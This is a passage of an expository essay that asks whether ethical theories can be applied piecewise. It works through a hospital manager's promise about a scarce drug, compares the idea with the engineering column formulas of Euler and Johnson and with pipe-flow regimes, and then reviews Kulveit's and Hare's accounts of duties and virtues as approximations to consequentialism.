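# Using several ethical theories, each where it is most reliable

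## Three kinds of ethical theory and the proposal to use them together

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers usually sort them into three families. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Deontologists hold that duties or rights require some acts and rule out others, even when violating them would do more good. Virtue ethicists explain right action in terms of good character. People who defend one of these theories normally hold that it applies to every case, so a consequentialist would apply the same theory to promises between friends and to vaccination budgets.

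Some philosophers reject that last step. They would follow consequentialism in some kinds of case, deontology in others and virtue ethics in still others, much as an engineer uses one formula for short columns and another for long ones. This piecewise approach groups cases with shared features into regions and assigns a different theory to each region. It is appealing mostly because each theory is very convincing about some cases and hard to believe about others.

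### What each theory gets right and wrong

Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, holds that we should promote the happiness or well-being of everyone affected. The argument for it is that everyone's well-being matters, and it is hard to explain why anyone should knowingly choose the worse outcome. On this view, nothing in the past matters in itself. A classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, not because the promise was made, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism explains. According to *Consequentialism* (2020), most consequentialists judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a person who saves a baby acts rightly even if unforeseeable harm follows.

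The standard case against the theory is a story by Judith Jarvis Thomson, which Julia Driver quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022). A surgeon has five patients who each need a different organ, and could save them all by killing a healthy person with the right, rare blood type. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. Thomson paired this story with another, in which a trolley's brakes fail and the driver can steer away from five people on the track and towards one. Most people think the driver may turn. Since both cases weigh one life against five, the numbers alone can't explain why people object to what the surgeon would do.

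A deontologist can readily explain why the surgeon may not kill the healthy person, who has a right not to be killed even if others would gain. Driver reports Philip Pettit's contrast between consequentialists, who want people to promote what is valuable, and deontologists, who want them to honour or respect it. Deontology runs into difficulty when respecting what is valuable has very bad consequences. If a murderer asks where the intended victim is hiding, a deontologist with a strict rule against lying must tell the truth or keep quiet. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes the same problem with a strict prohibition on killing, which holds even when killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from killing many more. Some deontologists therefore accept only what he calls threshold constraints, which are prohibitions that hold only up to a certain point.

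In Rosalind Hursthouse's formulation of virtue ethics, the right act is the one a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. This works well in the large part of life where no rule is useful and no calculation is worth making, such as comforting a friend or raising a child. A mother who was strictly impartial between her own children and everyone else's would be a bad mother. Virtue ethics works much less well when a committee has to write the rules for a transplant waiting list. "Do what a compassionate and honest person would do" does not settle whether to rank patients by time waited or by expected survival, and Driver records the complaint that virtue ethics gives poor guidance on how to structure laws. It may even give the wrong guidance, if an official moves a friend up the list out of loyalty. A virtue ethicist will answer that justice is a virtue too, which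 seems right, but the official still needs to know what justice requires of a waiting list.

None of these cases refutes a theory outright, because the theory's defenders can accept its strange answer about the case or revise the theory to avoid that answer. But the cases are a starting point for a piecewise approach, which uses each theory where it is most reliable.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

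A criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, can differ from a decision procedure, the method a person uses to decide what to do. Philosophers have discussed this difference at least since the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that the end which supplies the criterion need not be "the end at which we consciously aim". If people produce more happiness by acting from affection or honesty than by trying to benefit everybody, then on utilitarian principles they should act from those motives.

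Driver gives an everyday example in which Malory has promised to take Chris shopping for groceries, but Sam rings to say that the pipes have burst, and Malory goes to help Sam instead. Most people would approve. A consequentialist will say that the act was right because it did the most good, and a virtue ethicist will say that it was right because a kind and sensible person would have gone. Neither has to suppose that Malory thought in those terms. Driver also doubts that "try to maximise the good" is a good decision procedure in ordinary circumstances, even if it is the correct criterion of right action.

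Any proposal to use several ethical theories can be read as a proposal to use several decision procedures or several criteria of rightness. A convinced consequentialist could keep promises without calculating the consequences, calculate them when setting a hospital budget, and cultivate loyalty at home, all because that mixture has the best results. She looks like someone who follows three theories, but she has one criterion and three decision procedures. A more radical proponent thinks the criterion itself changes from one area of ethics to another, so that what makes it right to keep a promise differs in kind from what makes a budget right.

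### A promise and a scarce drug

Suppose a hospital manager controls the whole supply of a scarce drug. She has promised it to one patient, who needs all of it to survive. Before she hands it over, *n* other patients arrive, each of whom needs 1/*n* of the supply to survive. No more of the drug is coming, and the first patient refuses to release her from the promise.

The case adapts an older one. Foot (1967) used a drug shortage of this kind in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, and Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* built an argument on a case in which one person needs all of the drug and five others need a fifth each. The present case adds a promise, which Taurek's version lacks, to give the deontologist something definite to defend.

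A consequentialist compares deaths and then adds the side effects. Breaking the promise saves *n* people and loses one, a net gain of *n* − 1 lives. But patients who hear of it will trust the hospital's word less. Let *c* be the resulting harm, measured in lives. The consequentialist breaks the promise when *n* − 1 is greater than *c*. With *n* = 1 the net gain is zero, so any such harm is reason enough to keep the promise. With *n* = 5 she should break it unless *c* is at least 4, and with *n* = 1,000 she should almost certainly break it.

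For a deontologist, the first patient has a claim on the drug that the later arrivals lack. Sidgwick reported that common sense treats the duty to keep a promise as "peculiarly stringent and certain", but he also recorded doubts about whether a promise still binds after circumstances have materially changed. Five dying strangers might count as such a change. A fairly firm deontologist keeps the promise at *n* = 5. At *n* = 1,000, a strict deontologist still keeps it, but one who accepts a threshold almost certainly does not.

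The virtue ethicist's answer is the least definite. A trustworthy person keeps her word when only one life is at stake on each side. But nobody would call a manager compassionate if she let a thousand people die to keep her word. At *n* = 5, fidelity and compassion favor different choices, and two people of good character might well disagree.

| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 5 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
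| Consequentialism | Keep the promise | Break it, unless lost trust would cost four lives or more | Break it |
| Deontology | Keep it | Keep it | Strict version: keep it. Threshold version: break it |
| Virtue ethics | Keep it | Unclear | Break it |

So the choice of theory makes no practical difference at *n* = 1 and matters only to the strict deontologist at *n* = 1,000, but it matters a great deal at *n* = 5. Even without a promise, philosophers disagree about numbers of that size. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor says the usual choice is between saving the greater number and tossing a coin to give each person an equal chance, but he denies that we must choose between these. *Don't Count on Taurek* attributes to him, and to John Sanders before him, the view that numbers may decide whom to save when the difference is huge, but not when it is one person against five.

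### The piecewise approach in four claims

The legal scholar Christopher Stone gave one of the fullest accounts of a piecewise approach. He wanted to explain how people could have obligations to animals, species and ecosystems as well as to one another, and doubted that a single theory could cover them all. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, he proposed that moral activities should be "partitioned into several distinct domains", with different principles in each. His critic J. Baird Callicott (1994), in *Moral Monism in Environmental Ethics Defended*, took this to mean Kant's theory for fellow humans, Bentham's utilitarianism for sentient animals and Aldo Leopold's "land ethic" for the environment. Brennan (1992), in *Moral Pluralism and the Environment*, considered a division closer to everyday life, in which a person might think about public policy as a utilitarian but keep a promise to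 a friend without asking whether breaking it would do more good.

The manager's case falls in both of Brennan's regions, because she made a promise to an individual and is also allocating a public resource, so his division does not help her choose a theory. Stone's division by kind of being does not help her either, since everyone involved is human. To guide her, a piecewise approach would need to divide cases by something else, perhaps the size of the stakes or how predictable the results are.

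Whatever the regions are, the approach depends on four claims:

1. Each theory is reliable in some region.
2. No theory is reliable in every region.
3. People can recognise the regions, well enough and early enough to act on them.
4. Following the locally reliable theory gives better results than following any one theory throughout.

Reliability here means how often, or how closely, a theory's verdicts in a region match the correct ones. The hard cases above give some support to claims 1 and 2 if we trust the common judgments about those cases. Claim 4 does not follow from claims 1 and 2 alone, because a theory can be unreliable in a region and still be the best one available. Even if a different theory does better in each region, the gain from using the theories together depends on claim 3.

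An invented example shows how much depends on the selection rule, the rule that settles which theory governs a given case. Suppose there are a hundred cases, fifty in region A and fifty in region B. Theory X gives the correct verdict in 90 per cent of the cases in A and 70 per cent of those in B. For theory Y, the figures are 40 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B. Someone who follows X everywhere gets 80 cases right, and someone who always uses X in A and Y in B gets 85. But suppose the second person puts some cases in the wrong region, at the same rate in both regions and regardless of how hard the cases are. If she misplaces one case in six, she gets only 80 right, and if she misplaces more, she would do better to follow X everywhere.

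### Relativism, and theories with many duties

Moral relativism is the view that an act is right, relative to a group, just because the group deems it right; LibreTexts' *Ethical Pluralism* contrasts it with pluralism on this point. A piecewise approach is not relativist. Two managers in different countries who face the same choice with the same *n* should reach the same verdict, and if their societies approve of different ones, at least one society is mistaken. Domsky's (2001) *Evaluating Callicott's Attack on Stone's Moral Pluralism* quotes a note in which Stone held that there may be "really right" answers. Stone thought the way to find them is through several frameworks, each suited to its own domain. Domsky also distinguishes one person's use of several theories from a society in which different people hold different theories. Callicott accepts the second and objects only to the first.

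A single theory can also include many moral considerations. W. D. Ross listed basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, that a person weighs against each other in each case. A consequentialist can likewise value friendship and liberty as well as happiness, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* notes, theories in any of the three families can have one basic value or several. Wenz (1993), in *Minimal, Moderate, and Extreme Moral Pluralism*, thought that Stone and Callicott had failed to distinguish between kinds of pluralism in their dispute. He argued that every known theory is pluralistic in some minimal sense, and that a moderate pluralism avoids the defects Callicott found in the extreme kind, where a person moves between whole theories.

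The difference can be hard to see in practice. Suppose the manager's selection rule is to follow deontology for promises to individuals unless the stakes are enormous, and then to follow consequentialism. She keeps her promise at *n* = 5 and breaks it at *n* = 1,000. A threshold deontologist does the same. The two disagree only about why, and about what to do in new cases the threshold does not cover.

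### Choosing, consulting and weighing

Someone who accepts that several theories have something to offer can use them in at least three ways.

She can choose one theory for each case, which is the piecewise approach in the strict sense. Once the selection rule assigns the manager's case to deontology, the consequentialist verdict no longer affects what she does, however many lives are at stake. If that seems intolerable at some value of *n*, the remedy is to move the boundary, the line or zone between one region and the next.

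The manager can instead consult all the theories about every case and then use her judgment. Brennan preferred something close to this. He thought that relying on one theory was simplistic even for public policy. His example was a leisure development on farmland, where local jobs, wildlife, beauty and the history of the place all matter. He argued that one perspective may dominate in a certain kind of case without making the others irrelevant. A manager who consulted all the theories would notice at *n* = 5 that their verdicts conflict, and why, but she would have no formula for resolving the conflict.

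Alternatively, she can weigh the theories. She gives each theory a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and gives each option a number for how strongly that theory favours it, called its choiceworthiness. She then multiplies each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in consequentialism and 0.5 in deontology, and ignores virtue ethics and the loss of trust. Relative to keeping the promise, breaking it scores *n* − 1 under consequentialism and, let us assume, −10 under deontology. At *n* = 5 the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so she keeps the promise, and she switches once *n* passes 11. With a credence of 0.8 in consequentialism, she would already break it at *n* = 5, where the total is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. This method needs no regions or selection rule, but it does require a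 figure such as −10 that puts a broken promise on the same scale as lives.

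## Piecewise approximation in engineering and what the comparison requires

In piecewise approximation, an engineer covers a range of cases with several simple formulas, using each only where it is accurate. Columns, for example, can fail in two ways. A heavy load on a short, thick column squeezes the material until it yields, meaning it deforms permanently. A long, thin column buckles under a much smaller load, bowing sideways and collapsing as a plastic ruler does when someone stands it on end and presses.

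### Two formulas for a steel column

Leonhard Euler derived the formula for long columns in 1744. It gives the stress σ (the load divided by the area of the column's cross-section) at which a column buckles:

σ = π²E/λ²

E is the modulus of elasticity, which measures the material's stiffness. λ is the slenderness ratio, the column's effective length divided by its radius of gyration. The radius of gyration measures roughly how far the material lies from the centre of the cross-section, and for a solid square bar it is the width divided by √12. The effective length equals the real length if both ends can pivot, and half that if both ends are rigid.

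The University of Washington's *Compression and Buckling* derives Euler's formula by considering a column that has already bowed slightly. The load pushes off-centre and tends to bend the column further, while the column's stiffness tends to straighten it. The buckling load is the smallest load at which these effects balance, and dividing it by the column's cross-sectional area gives Euler's formula. The derivation assumes that the column starts out perfectly straight, that the load is exactly central, and that stress stays proportional to strain, the fraction by which the material shortens. Short columns break the last assumption because the steel starts to yield before the column can buckle. Euler's formula doesn't include the yield stress, so it can give a buckling stress above the yield stress.

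For short columns engineers can use a formula that J. B. Johnson developed in 1893:

σ = σy[1 − σyλ²/(4π²E)]

Here σy is the yield stress. Plotted against λ, the formula is a parabola that falls from the yield stress at λ = 0. According to the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Analysis of Simple Columns* (1986), short-column formulas have "no theoretical justification" of the kind Euler's has. Engineers use them because they fit the test data. In Johnson's formula, one constant comes from experiment (the yield stress roughly approximates it), and the other is chosen to make the parabola tangent to Euler's curve.

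Suppose a steel has an E of 200 gigapascals, which is 200,000 megapascals (MPa), and a yield stress of 250 MPa. The formulas then give these failure stresses:

| Slenderness λ | Euler (MPa) | Johnson (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 790 | 230 |
| 100 | 197 | 171 |
| 126 | 125 | 125 |
| 150 | 88 | 72 |
| 200 | 49 | −67 |

For example, a solid steel bar 30 mm square with ends that can pivot is about 43 cm long at λ = 50. Euler's formula implies that it can carry 72 tonnes, but the steel would yield at about 23. Johnson's formula gives a believable 21 tonnes. At λ = 200 the bar is 1.73 m long, and Johnson's formula gives a negative strength, which is impossible, while Euler's gives about 4.5 tonnes.

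The curves meet at λ = π√(2E/σy), which for this steel is about 126. Both formulas give 125 MPa there, half the yield stress, and both curves fall at the same rate, about 2 MPa per unit of λ. Switching formulas at a slightly wrong λ therefore barely changes the calculated stress. At λ = 120, Euler's formula gives 137 MPa and Johnson's gives 136. The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory lets designers treat any steel column with a slenderness above 120 as long, without further calculation.

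The engineer has to look at λ to choose a formula, because the answers alone don't show which one to trust. Johnson's figure is never above Euler's, so someone who always took the lower figure to be safe would use Johnson's formula for every column and would wrongly conclude that a 1.73 m steel bar can't support any load.

A single equation can also cover both regions. In 1889 Engesser proposed keeping Euler's formula but replacing E with the tangent modulus, the slope of the material's stress–strain curve at the stress in question. In a long column that slope is E, so Euler's formula is unchanged. In a short column the steel is softening, which lowers the slope and therefore the predicted strength. Basquin (1924), in *Tangent Modulus and the Strength of Steel Columns in Tests*, checked the idea against more than 200 column tests from the US Bureau of Standards. The equation is awkward to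 use because the slope depends on the stress the engineer is trying to find. It also overestimates the strength of very short columns.

The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory describes an even more sophisticated version, the reduced modulus equation, as theoretically more correct. It is accurate for specimens made and tested with extreme care, but it gives loads that are too high for other columns. A theoretically more correct equation can evidently be a worse guide to ordinary columns, and designers prefer the tangent modulus.

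### Pipes, where the middle has no formula

At low speeds, liquid flows through a pipe in smooth layers, which engineers call laminar flow. At high speeds, the flow is turbulent and full of eddies. Engineers usually predict which will occur from the Reynolds number, Re, which is the flow speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the liquid's kinematic viscosity (roughly, its resistance to flowing, relative to its density). To calculate how much pressure the liquid will lose along the pipe, they also need the friction factor *f*.

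Wassgren (2021), in *Pipe Flows*, gives the friction factor as *f* = 64/Re for laminar flow, up to a Reynolds number (Re) of about 2,300. For turbulent flow in smooth pipes, he gives Blasius's approximation, *f* = 0.316/Re^(1/4), which holds from 4,000 to 100,000. Between these ranges, he says, one can at best put bounds on the friction factor. The bounds are wide, since at Re = 3,000 the laminar formula gives 0.021 and the turbulent one, extended below its range, gives 0.043.

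The two pipe-flow formulas agree at a Reynolds number of about 1,190, where the flow is normally laminar and there is no boundary between flow regimes. The column curves meet where the engineer should switch because Johnson's parabola has a constant chosen to make them meet there, whereas no one chose the constants in the pipe formulas for that purpose.

The middle zone is difficult because stretches of smooth flow alternate along the pipe with what Osborne Reynolds in 1883 called "flashes" of eddying flow. *Kolmogorovian turbulence in transitional pipe flows* (2017) concludes that the flashes are ordinary turbulence, so the flow is a mixture of two familiar phases. One can then write the friction factor as an average of the laminar and turbulent values, weighted by the share of the flow that is turbulent. But this predicts the friction factor only if one knows that share in advance. In *Driving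 determines the dynamics in transitional pipe flows*, Cerbus and Mullin (2021) instead calculated the share from the friction they had measured.

They also found that the Reynolds number alone does not determine the share. In about 400 runs, they started with turbulent flow and suddenly cut its speed. A raised tank fed some of the pipes at constant pressure, and motor-driven syringes fed one pipe at a constant flow rate. At Reynolds numbers between roughly 1,750 and 2,000, the flow from the tank always became smooth again, while the flow from the syringes stayed partly turbulent. The starting state matters too. According to *Experimental investigation of laminar turbulent intermittency in pipe flow* (2010), any friction factor between the two curves can occur above a Reynolds number of 2,000.

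### Five conditions, and whether ethics meets them

Euler's and Johnson's formulas can be compared for short columns because both estimate the same quantity, the stress at which a column fails. Ethical theories would also need a common quantity to approximate, and the obvious candidate is the correct verdict. When five other patients need the promised drug, a consequentialist and a deontologist disagree about the same question, whether the hospital manager may break her promise. Virtue ethicists often judge people rather than acts, but Hursthouse's account of right action also applies to the manager's choice. So this condition is probably satisfied, at least for someone who thinks that correct verdicts exist. But a verdict is much coarser than a stress. An act can only be required, permitted or forbidden, which leaves little room for a theory to be nearly right.

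Engineers can also measure error. They load columns in a press until they fail, and the results don't depend on which formula the engineer prefers. The nearest thing in ethics is to compare a theory's verdicts with people's considered judgments about cases, such as the judgment that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five. These judgments are some evidence, but much weaker. Once a short bar has failed at a third of the 790 MPa that Euler's formula predicts, nobody can go on defending that figure. A consequentialist can accept that the surgeon ought to operate and explain away other people's horror, and no experiment will show that she is wrong. The judgments are also least useful where a piecewise approach needs them most, because nearly everyone agrees about the surgeon but people disagree about the manager at *n* = 5.

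The lack of a measurement would matter less if there were a safe direction to err. A designer who is unsure how strong a column is can make it thicker, and the University of Washington notes recommend keeping loads well below the calculated buckling load for this reason. The manager can't do anything similar, because if she errs towards keeping promises, more patients die, and if she errs towards saving lives, she may wrong the patient who relied on her word.

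It also matters that engineers can work out a column's slenderness, λ, without using either formula. Slenderness depends on the column's length, cross-section and end supports, all of which an engineer can check before choosing between Euler and Johnson. Only the changeover point comes from the formulas. Some moral features can likewise be identified without choosing a theory. The consequentialist and the deontologist will count the same number of patients and agree about whether the manager made a promise. Other features depend on the theory, even when their descriptions sound neutral. A consequentialist will take "high stakes" to mean that a lot of well-being is at risk, while a deontologist may think the stakes are already high when one person's rights are at risk. If the manager has to decide which of them is correct before she can sort her case, she has more or less chosen her theory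 already.

Even a variable that everyone can measure may be the wrong one, or only one of several that matter. Researchers had generally assumed that the Reynolds number was enough to describe the transition to turbulence, until Cerbus and Mullin showed that how the flow is driven also matters. Someone who divides moral cases by the number of people affected could be making a similar mistake, and it would be hard to notice without a way to measure error.

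At the boundary around λ = 126, the engineer can use either formula because they give nearly the same answer. The manager's choice of theory can matter much more at the boundary. Suppose she follows deontology up to *n* = 11 and consequentialism from *n* = 12. With eleven patients waiting, she keeps her promise and eleven people die, but with twelve she breaks it and one person dies. A miscount of one patient would therefore change who lives. Her verdict has to switch somewhere because she can't half keep the promise, and the switch would be harmless if the two options were about equally good at that point. But that they are is a claim about the correct moral view, and it needs an argument beyond the fact that she has drawn a line there.

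People can still use formulas that don't match if they know where the gap is. An engineer with a flow at Re = 3,000 can choose a pump powerful enough for the higher friction factor. A moral philosopher could similarly say that the theories are reliable for small *n* and large *n*, but that none is reliable in between. I think this would be more honest than drawing a sharp line, but the manager would still have to decide who gets the drug.

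Finally, engineers often have a deeper theory that explains why the regions lie where they do. The theory of how steel stretches and yields explains why Euler's formula fails for short columns, and the tangent modulus equation covers long and short columns together. Engineers could have found the two regions without this theory by testing columns, and Johnson's formula would fit the data just as well if nobody knew why. But an explanation makes it much safer to apply the formulas to a new alloy. If a steel yields at 500 MPa instead of 250, for example, engineers can use the theory to calculate that the changeover moves from λ = 126 to about 89 before they test any columns.

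An ethical counterpart would explain why promises call for one theory and hospital budgets for another, and would guide the manager in cases nobody has considered. Consequentialism could provide this explanation if it can show when following duties has the best results, but it would leave only one criterion of rightness. Someone who wants the criterion itself to vary needs a different explanation or must accept having none.

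### Wimsatt's case for piecewise approximation

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, makes the general case for working this way in *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings: Piecewise Approximations to Reality* (2007). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book starts from the premise that people are limited beings in a complex world. Because they have little time, poor memories and noisy data, they can't work everything out from first principles as an all-knowing calculator could. They rely instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort but don't guarantee a correct answer.

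Another advantage of heuristics is that their errors tend to be systematic. Because a heuristic fails in particular kinds of cases, people can learn where not to trust it and use the pattern of failures to improve it. Wimsatt's main example comes from early genetics. Geneticists estimated the distance between two genes on a chromosome from how often offspring inherited them separately. If gene B lies between A and C, the simplest model adds the figures for A–B and B–C to get the figure for A–C. For distant genes, the measured figure was sometimes lower than this sum because a chromosome can cross over more than once between them, which hides some of the exchanges. This discovery led to a better model.

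Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, lists seven ways in which a model can be false. The mildest is that it applies only locally, so it is false only if someone applies it more broadly. Other models are idealisations whose conditions never occur in nature. Euler's formula fits this description well, since no real column is perfectly straight. Others are "phenomenological": they describe or predict the data without any claim that their variables correspond to something real. Johnson's parabola is close to this. A model near the serious end of the list gives a completely wrong-headed picture, and many of the things in it do not exist. Wimsatt also insists that how close a fit is close enough depends on what the model is for.

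Wimsatt does not seem to have extended this into a theory of ethics. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the book's topics as robustness, heuristics, complex systems, reduction and emergence, and American Scientist (2008) treats it as a book about how science, especially biology, is done. A recent restatement, *Re-Engineering Wimsatt for Limited Beings* (2026), also presents his view as a philosophy of science. He does criticise ideals of perfect rationality, and a set of course notes, *William Wimsatt, Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings*, mentions a "shifty utilitarian" who can justify any behaviour as rational after the fact. But that argument is about rationality and doesn't assign ethical theories to regions.

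Other people can still use his argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* suggests that people's cognitive limits pose a serious challenge to theories of moral action as well as to theories of rationality. The manager has such limits, and she may do better with a few rules of thumb than by trying to calculate every effect of breaking her word. This supports using several decision procedures, but it gives no reason to think that there are several criteria of rightness. In the engineering case, columns fail for different reasons regardless of how much time engineers have.

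His list also helps separate two things a person might mean by calling deontology an approximation. She might mean that it is true of promises and false only when someone extends it to hospital budgets. Or she might think that there are no basic rights or duties, but that deontology is still a good way to predict which acts are right, much as Johnson's parabola predicts when a short column will fail. A consequentialist can accept only the second view.

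## Duties and virtues as approximations to consequentialism

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, takes the second view and extends it to virtue ethics. He wrote in 2022 for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money and are therefore tempted to calculate a lot. He thinks consequentialism is the full theory of right action, but is so hard to apply that people often get better consequences by keeping to duties and cultivating virtues. He calls deontology and virtue ethics "effective theories", a term from physics for simplified versions of a deeper theory that keep only what matters for the problem at hand. On this view, people use different theories for different decisions, but consequences still determine which actions are right.

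### Why people can't just calculate

Kulveit thinks direct calculation works when there are few options and their results are predictable. A paramedic with several casualties, each with a different chance of survival, can reasonably work out whom to treat first. Calculation becomes much harder when there are many options and their effects interact. Jakob Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). Thirty ingredients that taste different in combination make about 1.07 billion possible salads, and someone who could imagine one salad per second would need 34 years to find the best. A hospital manager with thirty possible reforms has just as many packages to compare, and each would take her longer than a second to judge.

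People also fail to look far enough ahead. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a small model of an online network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. If she looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better, scoring −0.088 against −0.297 for sanctioning only the extremists. But sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly, so at ten steps sanctioning only the extremists scores better. Over unlimited time, the scores are −0.634 for sanctioning only the extremists and −0.955 for all three.

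Kulveit's first remedy is to use rules. The effects of a single lie are hard to predict, and hard to check afterwards because nobody sees what would have happened without it. People have far more evidence about the effects of lying in general. A rule against lying lets them exclude a whole class of acts that usually turn out badly. Rules can also greatly reduce the number of plans to consider. A plan with ten steps and four options at each step has 1,048,576 versions, while a rule that forbids two of the options at each step leaves 1,024.

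Following a rule takes less computation than weighing consequences only for some rules. Stenseke cites a result by Lindner and colleagues that a computer can check whether a plan violates a duty in time proportional to the plan's size. The utilitarian check belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe no method can solve quickly once they get large. Yet Stenseke concludes that deontology is in many cases not computationally simpler. Recognising that a rule applies takes computation, and so does finding out beforehand that it is a good rule. Some rules also take a lot of computation to follow. If there are two possible acts, five preferences per person and eight billion people, a version of the Golden Rule that considers everyone's preferences takes 80 billion checks, even if the agent already knows all the preferences. Kulveit's premise is therefore most convincing for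 simple prohibitions that a community has tested for a long time, such as "don't lie".

Kulveit's argument for virtue starts from delegation. A driver whose car makes a strange noise can't tell the mechanic what to do. Even "get rid of the noise" is a risky instruction, since a reckless mechanic could follow it by removing part of the brake. She is better off finding an honest and competent mechanic. Kulveit thinks people are in the same position with their future selves, who will make most of their decisions in situations they can't foresee now. What someone does today changes both the world and the person who will be deciding tomorrow, and he thinks the second effect, which virtue ethicists attend to, is often larger.

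Kulveit doesn't claim much originality here, and credits Derek Parfit and Toby Ord with similar ideas. Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that a noble character should be "a paramount end" for each person, but that happiness is the standard for which character counts as noble. Ord discusses several versions of global consequentialism, which judges everything by its consequences, including acts, motives and rules. An awkward result is that the best character for someone to have may sometimes lead her to an act that isn't the best one available. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency.

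The claim that an act's effects on character are often larger than its other effects is plausible for habits that people exercise every day, such as telling the truth. It is much less plausible for the manager with the promised drug when *n* = 1,000. Breaking her word might make her somewhat less reliable, but it would be strange to think this mattered more than 999 lives.

### Three relations borrowed from physics

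Kulveit uses physics to explain how a full theory and its approximations can coexist. Quantum mechanics describes atoms more deeply than Newtonian mechanics, but scientists who simulate molecules often use basically Newtonian models, because the same computer can then simulate larger systems for longer. He calls such methods Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative does better in one respect, such as accuracy, without doing worse in another, such as time. In ethics, a nurse with ten seconds to answer a patient's question will probably do better by following the rule "tell the truth" than by attempting any calculation she could finish, while a health ministry with a year to plan a vaccination programme has time to compare outcomes.

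Physicists also use a deeper theory to make small corrections to a simpler one. They keep Newton's law of gravity and add terms calculated from general relativity, which for Mercury shift the orbit by about a hundredth of a degree per century. A doctor might similarly keep her patients' secrets as a matter of duty and consider consequences only to work out narrow exceptions, such as warning a person whom a patient has threatened to kill. The analogy is limited because physicists can calculate how small the correction is and know that the method fails when it is large. When the manager corrects her duty to keep a promise to account for 999 lives, the correction reverses the conclusion, and it is hard to see in what sense the duty was approximately right.

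In the third relation, the simpler theory is a limiting case of the deeper one, as Newton's mechanics is of relativity at speeds far below that of light. A duty of truthfulness can be a limiting case of consequentialism. For example, a doctor could spare a patient 10 units of distress with a comforting lie, but there is a 25 per cent chance that he finds out. If he does, each of their *N* later consultations will be worth one unit less because he no longer believes her. The expected loss is *N*/4, so the lie does more good only if *N* is below 40. If she will see him 200 more times, the expected loss is 50, far more than the 10 units the lie would spare him, and consequentialism agrees with the duty. The expected loss is only 0.25 if she will see him just once more, so consequentialism then favours the lie and disagrees with the duty.

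The deeper theory here shows where the simpler one should stop working. Kulveit similarly takes strange thought experiments to mark the limits of an ethical theory's validity or suggest modifications to it, whereas others would say the experiments refute the theory.

### Hare's archangels and proles

R. M. Hare had developed a more detailed view of this kind decades earlier. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) separates two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people rely on fairly simple principles and feelings from their upbringing. At the critical level, they work out what is best for everyone in the particular case. An "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses would need only critical thinking. A "prole", named after the lower class in Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically at all and has to take principles from other people. Everyone resembles both to some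 degree. For Hare, the right act is the one the archangel would choose, and intuitive thinking gives the rest of us a "working approximation" to it.

Kulveit assumes that consequentialism is the full theory, whereas Hare argues for it. Hare thinks that anyone who makes a moral judgment about a situation must accept the same judgment about every exactly similar situation, including hypothetical ones in which they occupy each of the other people's positions. He says nobody can accept a judgment on those terms unless it favours the action that is best overall for everyone involved, which is the action a utilitarian would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, this argument attracted much attention and almost as much scepticism, because it seemed implausible that the logic of moral words could commit people to one particular ethical theory.

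Critical thinking also selects the intuitive principles, based on what happens when real people accept them. A flat prohibition on adultery may have better results than a principle that allows it when a marriage is already breaking up, because some people are very good at convincing themselves that a marriage is breaking up. The principle with the exception might do more good if everyone applied it accurately. Unusual cases don't refute a principle chosen this way, just as wearing a seat belt is sensible if it reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions, even if it increases the risk in the other 5 per cent.

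Hare thinks people should use critical thinking when two of their principles conflict. In his example, he has promised to take his children on a picnic when a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. His intuitions conflict, so they can't settle what he should do. He thinks people should also think critically when a situation differs from those in which they learned their principles and the difference might matter, or when they are deciding which principles to hold and teach. He warns against it under stress or when time is short, because people easily "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. Beyond this, he thinks philosophy can't determine when a person should think critically, because that depends on how far she can trust her own powers of thought and character.

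By these standards the manager probably ought to think critically, because her duty to keep her word conflicts with her duty to save lives, and her upbringing is unlikely to have covered scarce drugs. However, McDonough (1992) argues in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that intuitive rules must conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people will need to think critically very often. If so, the rules save much less effort than they seem to.

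Hare also refuses to call his intuitive principles rules of thumb. A navigator doesn't feel bad about departing from a rule of thumb, but someone who has good reason to lie should still feel bad about lying. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he would feel guilty anyway, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

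Bernard Williams objected that nobody can combine these attitudes. A person who feels the guilt sees the lie as bad, while the archangel sees only satisfied preferences and treats the guilt as a way to produce them. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics, victory and the general principles of war at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this answer convincing for rules of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop helping, but much less convincing for principles that are supposed to make people feel guilty. Kulveit has the same problem, because he wants effective altruists to take duties seriously while believing that duties are approximations.

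### What a deontologist denies

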